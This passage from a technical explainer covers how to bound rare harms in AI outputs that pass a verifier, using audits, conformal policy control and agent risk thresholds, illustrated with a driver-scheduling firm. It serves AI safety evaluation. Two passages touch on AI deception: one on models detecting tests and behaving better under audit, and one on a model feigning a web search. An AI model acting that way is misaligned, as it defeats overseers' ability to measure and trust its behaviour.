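Drug companies use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age. The limit for a subgroup is weaker because it is calculated from that subgroup's members alone. If 2,500 of the firm's 30,000 clean audits cover December schedules, the limit is 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 833 for December.

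A safe system can easily fail such an audit. If λ were 1 in 20,000, the chance of 30,000 clean audits would be only 22%. The firm can plan a larger audit that tolerates a few failures, since one harm in about 47,400 audits, or two in 63,000, also supports a limit of 1 in 10,000. It has to fix the size beforehand, because the limit no longer holds if it keeps auditing until the results look good. It also can't find a problem, change the specification and count the same audits again. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, require fresh audits after any change the old ones prompted.

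### Two ways to show a loophole share of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the firm has added a clause on working hours and now wants to show that λ is at most 1 in 10,000, with p still close to 2%. It can audit accepted schedules directly, or it can audit unfiltered drafts and use the inequality λ ≤ P(H)/p. The second method requires showing that P(H) is at most 2 in a million.

| | Audit unfiltered drafts | Audit accepted schedules |
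|---|---|---|
| Limit to establish | P(H) ≤ 2 in a million | λ ≤ 1 in 10,000 |
| Clean audits needed | 1.5 million | 30,000 |
| Drafts needed | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

Both methods need the same number of drafts, because only one draft in 50 passes. With direct auditing, people don't have to judge the other 49.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse a closely related problem, in which a search tool discards documents and a lawyer wants to know how many relevant ones it missed. When the discarded pile is a small part of the collection, auditing only that pile takes far fewer judgements than auditing the whole collection. Auditing only the retained documents gives no useful limit on the number missed, however many the lawyer reads. Similarly, the firm can't bound the number of loopholes among accepted drafts by inspecting rejected ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that if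 a method has to work wherever the errors are, no way of choosing what to inspect improves on a simple random audit by more than a constant factor.

Fewer audits are enough when the pool is fixed. By their formula, about 12,600 clean audits of the firm's 20,000 accepted schedules would show that at most two are loopholes. But the result would cover only that week's pool, and a firm that runs one schedule a week would do better to audit that schedule. Estimating λ is more useful for systems that execute too many outputs for anyone to inspect.

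### When the base distribution has a long record

A firm may be able to use its existing records instead of auditing 1.5 million unfiltered drafts from scratch, which would be impractical. A national carrier with 3,000 depots, each running one dispatcher's schedule a week, accumulates 1.5 million depot-weeks in under ten years. If no driver died of exhaustion in that time, the record supports an upper limit of 2 in a million on the risk of that harm per depot-week, provided the weeks are close to independent.

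Such a record comes from schedules that people drove, and injured drivers complain, so it can include slow harms and harms that no auditor would have thought to look for. It also remains useful when the firm rewrites its specification or replaces its verifier, because the limit P(H)/p applies to any filter with pass rate p. A direct audit of accepted schedules no longer applies once the verifier starts accepting different ones.

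However, the record describes dispatchers, so it applies to a drafting model only if the model's schedules have the same distribution as theirs. For overwork, the limit stays at the 10% found earlier, no matter how long the record is.

### Conformal Policy Control

A firm that wants to replace its trusted drafting model with a better one can still use the old model's record. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trusted policy, whose risk the user already accepts, with a new policy trained to perform better. The combined policy weights each output by the smaller of its probability under the new policy and β times its probability under the trusted one, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A small enough β reproduces the trusted policy, and a very large β reproduces the new one.

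To set β, the firm first runs the trusted policy and records whether each schedule broke a constraint. It then tries values of β in increasing order. To estimate how often the combined policy would break a constraint at each value, it weights every record by the ratio of the schedule's probability under the combined policy to its probability under the trusted one. It also adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, to represent the next output, whose loss is still unknown. When the weighted average first exceeds the user's tolerance, the firm stops and keeps the previous β. It doesn't search all the values for the largest β with an acceptable estimate, because that would favour policies whose risk happens to be underestimated in the data.

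Suppose there are only three possible schedules, A, B and C. Schedule C breaks the constraint, and the firm tolerates a breach 5% of the time. The firm has 1,000 calibration records, 10 of which are breaches.

| Schedule | Trusted policy | New policy | Combined policy, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 55.6% |
| B | 9% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 4.4% |

The weighted average is 4.9% at β = 0.8 and 5.2% at β = 0.9, so a firm that raises β in steps of 0.1 would choose 0.8. The firm can then draw from the combined policy by rejection sampling.

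Schedule C becomes 4.4 times as likely as under the trusted policy, even though β is below 1, because the cap leaves only 18% of the probability and rescaling divides by that 18%. This is the largest possible increase (0.8/0.18 ≈ 4.4), so harms that nobody recorded can also become at most 4.4 times as likely as under the trusted policy. The 5% tolerance covers only the constraint recorded in the calibration data.

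Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s

where α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss, and s measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were different. The theorem assumes that the trusted policy really meets the tolerance and that both policies can produce the same outputs. A firm with a verifier would therefore have to compare the two policies after filtering. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds of updates, so the software approximates them and the proof doesn't strictly cover it. Finally, the guarantee is an average over situations and calibration sets, and the risk in one particular week can be much higher.

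In one experiment, a model chose which data to learn from, subject to an artificial constraint on three datasets. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell, sometimes below that of an unconstrained model. In another, a small language model searched for sequences that scored well on a synthetic imitation of a protein-design problem. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. (A third experiment, on medical questions, tested a related method that filters claims instead of changing the policy.)

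These tolerances are thousands of times looser than 1 in 10,000. The imaginary record alone means that a strict tolerance requires many calibration records. If the combined policy may make some output 50 times as likely, the imaginary record has a weight of 50, and keeping its contribution below 1 in 10,000 takes about 500,000 calibration records, even if none of them shows a breach.

### Risk among the actions a filter lets through

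Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, give a bound that holds with high probability, for AI agents that act through software tools. Their system scores the risk of each proposed action. It can execute actions below a threshold directly, and it sends riskier ones to a check, a sandbox or a human. Let R be the average loss among the n calibration records below a threshold, with losses between 0 and 1. If the designers fix K possible thresholds in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average loss is at most r for every threshold that satisfies

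R + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ r

The square root is a margin for sampling error. In a simulation with 40,000 records, 20 thresholds and 90% confidence, the margin was about 0.010, so the rule could not certify limits much below 0.014, although the true risk was under 0.005. The true risk never exceeded a certified limit. The margin is far too wide for rare harms. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million records, even with a single threshold and 95% confidence, because the formula allows for losses that vary as much as a coin toss. The rule of three needs only 30,000 records for a harm that either happens or doesn't.

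Both bounds require independent records. Successive actions by one agent depend on each other, so Zhang and colleagues use only one record from each run. The firm faces the same problem if it audits 50 schedules from each of 600 weeks. Most of the accepted schedules may be bad in a holiday week with too few drivers, and none may be bad in an ordinary week. The 30,000 audits could then provide little more information than 600 independent ones, which would raise the limit from 0.01% to 0.5%.

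The bound also applies to the accepted actions as a whole, and a subset chosen afterwards can be riskier. Suppose the firm runs the cheapest of every 100 accepted schedules and wants the risk to be at most 1 in 1,000. If it audits random accepted schedules, it has to allow for the cheapest ones being up to 100 times as risky as the average, which takes 300,000 clean audits. If it repeats the whole procedure and audits only the cheapest schedule from each 100, it needs 3,000. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a general version of this and advise designers to "audit the workflow, not the distribution".

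### Harms that audits miss

The rule of three assumes that auditors recognize every harm they see. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimated how often 30 expert reviewers recognized that medical care had harmed a patient. The best reviewer caught 93% of cases, the worst caught 5.6%, and the average was 65%. If auditors catch only a fraction d of harms, the limit after n clean audits is 3/(nd) rather than 3/n.

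| Share of harms that auditors catch | Limit on λ after 30,000 clean audits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 65% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 5.6% | 1 in 560 |
| 0% | none |

The last row matters most for unmodeled harm. If the auditors have the same blind spots as the people who wrote the specification, they will miss the same loopholes, and more audits will make the firm more confident without reducing the risk from those loopholes.

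A dispatcher who reads a schedule on the day it's drafted can't see harms that appear later, such as a back injury that a driver develops after months of similar weeks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no adverse events, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. Longer follow-up helps detect late harms, but the firm has to run the schedules in the meantime.

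Other harms are too rare for the sample to be likely to catch. An audit that limits λ to 1 in 10,000 could still leave 100 harms in a million uses. Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean test should shift someone's beliefs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A clean run of 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely if the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 as if it is 1 in 1,000, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. For harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

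Statistical methods can help estimate the risk of harms too rare to appear in a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the queries most likely to trigger a behaviour, and their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful outputs and uses rare-event statistics to estimate how often they would occur without steering. Both methods rely on a judge to recognize the harm, so they don't account for harms the judge misses.

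An audit can also mislead if the drafting model behaves better when it detects that it is being audited. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked an OpenAI model to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The firm can largely avoid this problem by generating schedules as usual and then choosing at random which ones to audit.

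### When the situation or the generator changes

These limits apply only to the distribution that produced the audited outputs. If a fraction v of the probability in the accepted distribution moves to other schedules, λ can rise by as much as v. A shift of 1% could therefore raise the loophole share from 0.01% to 1.01%. Ma and Zhao compare a successful audit to a licence that expires when the developer retrains the model or the candidates drift. A change in the world can also make an audit out of date, even if the schedules stay the same, for example if roadworks turn a safe nine-hour route into a fourteen-hour one.

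Williams and colleagues tested how well a record applies to a new generator. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour before release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast, for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live system, and little from changes in what users asked. With an error that large, the firm's limit of 1 in 10,000 would become about 1 in 480.

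The firm can easily monitor the pass rate for warning signs between audits. It expects about 200 acceptances in 10,000 drafts, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 40 by chance. If only 50 drafts pass, p has dropped to about 0.5% and the amplification factor has risen from 50 to 200. If loopholes still make up 0.004% of drafts, as in the main example, their share of accepted schedules has risen from 0.2% to 0.8%. The cause might be a week that is harder to schedule, a change in the drafting model or a fault in the verifier. In any of these cases, the old audit no longer applies.

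A steady pass rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because schedules that exploit loopholes can replace honest ones in equal numbers. A rising rate can also be a bad sign, as it was for the drafting model trained to pass more often. The firm should therefore audit again after any large change in p, and after every retraining even if p stays the same. Until it does, a limit on draws gives some protection against a sudden fall in p, because the system will abstain more often.
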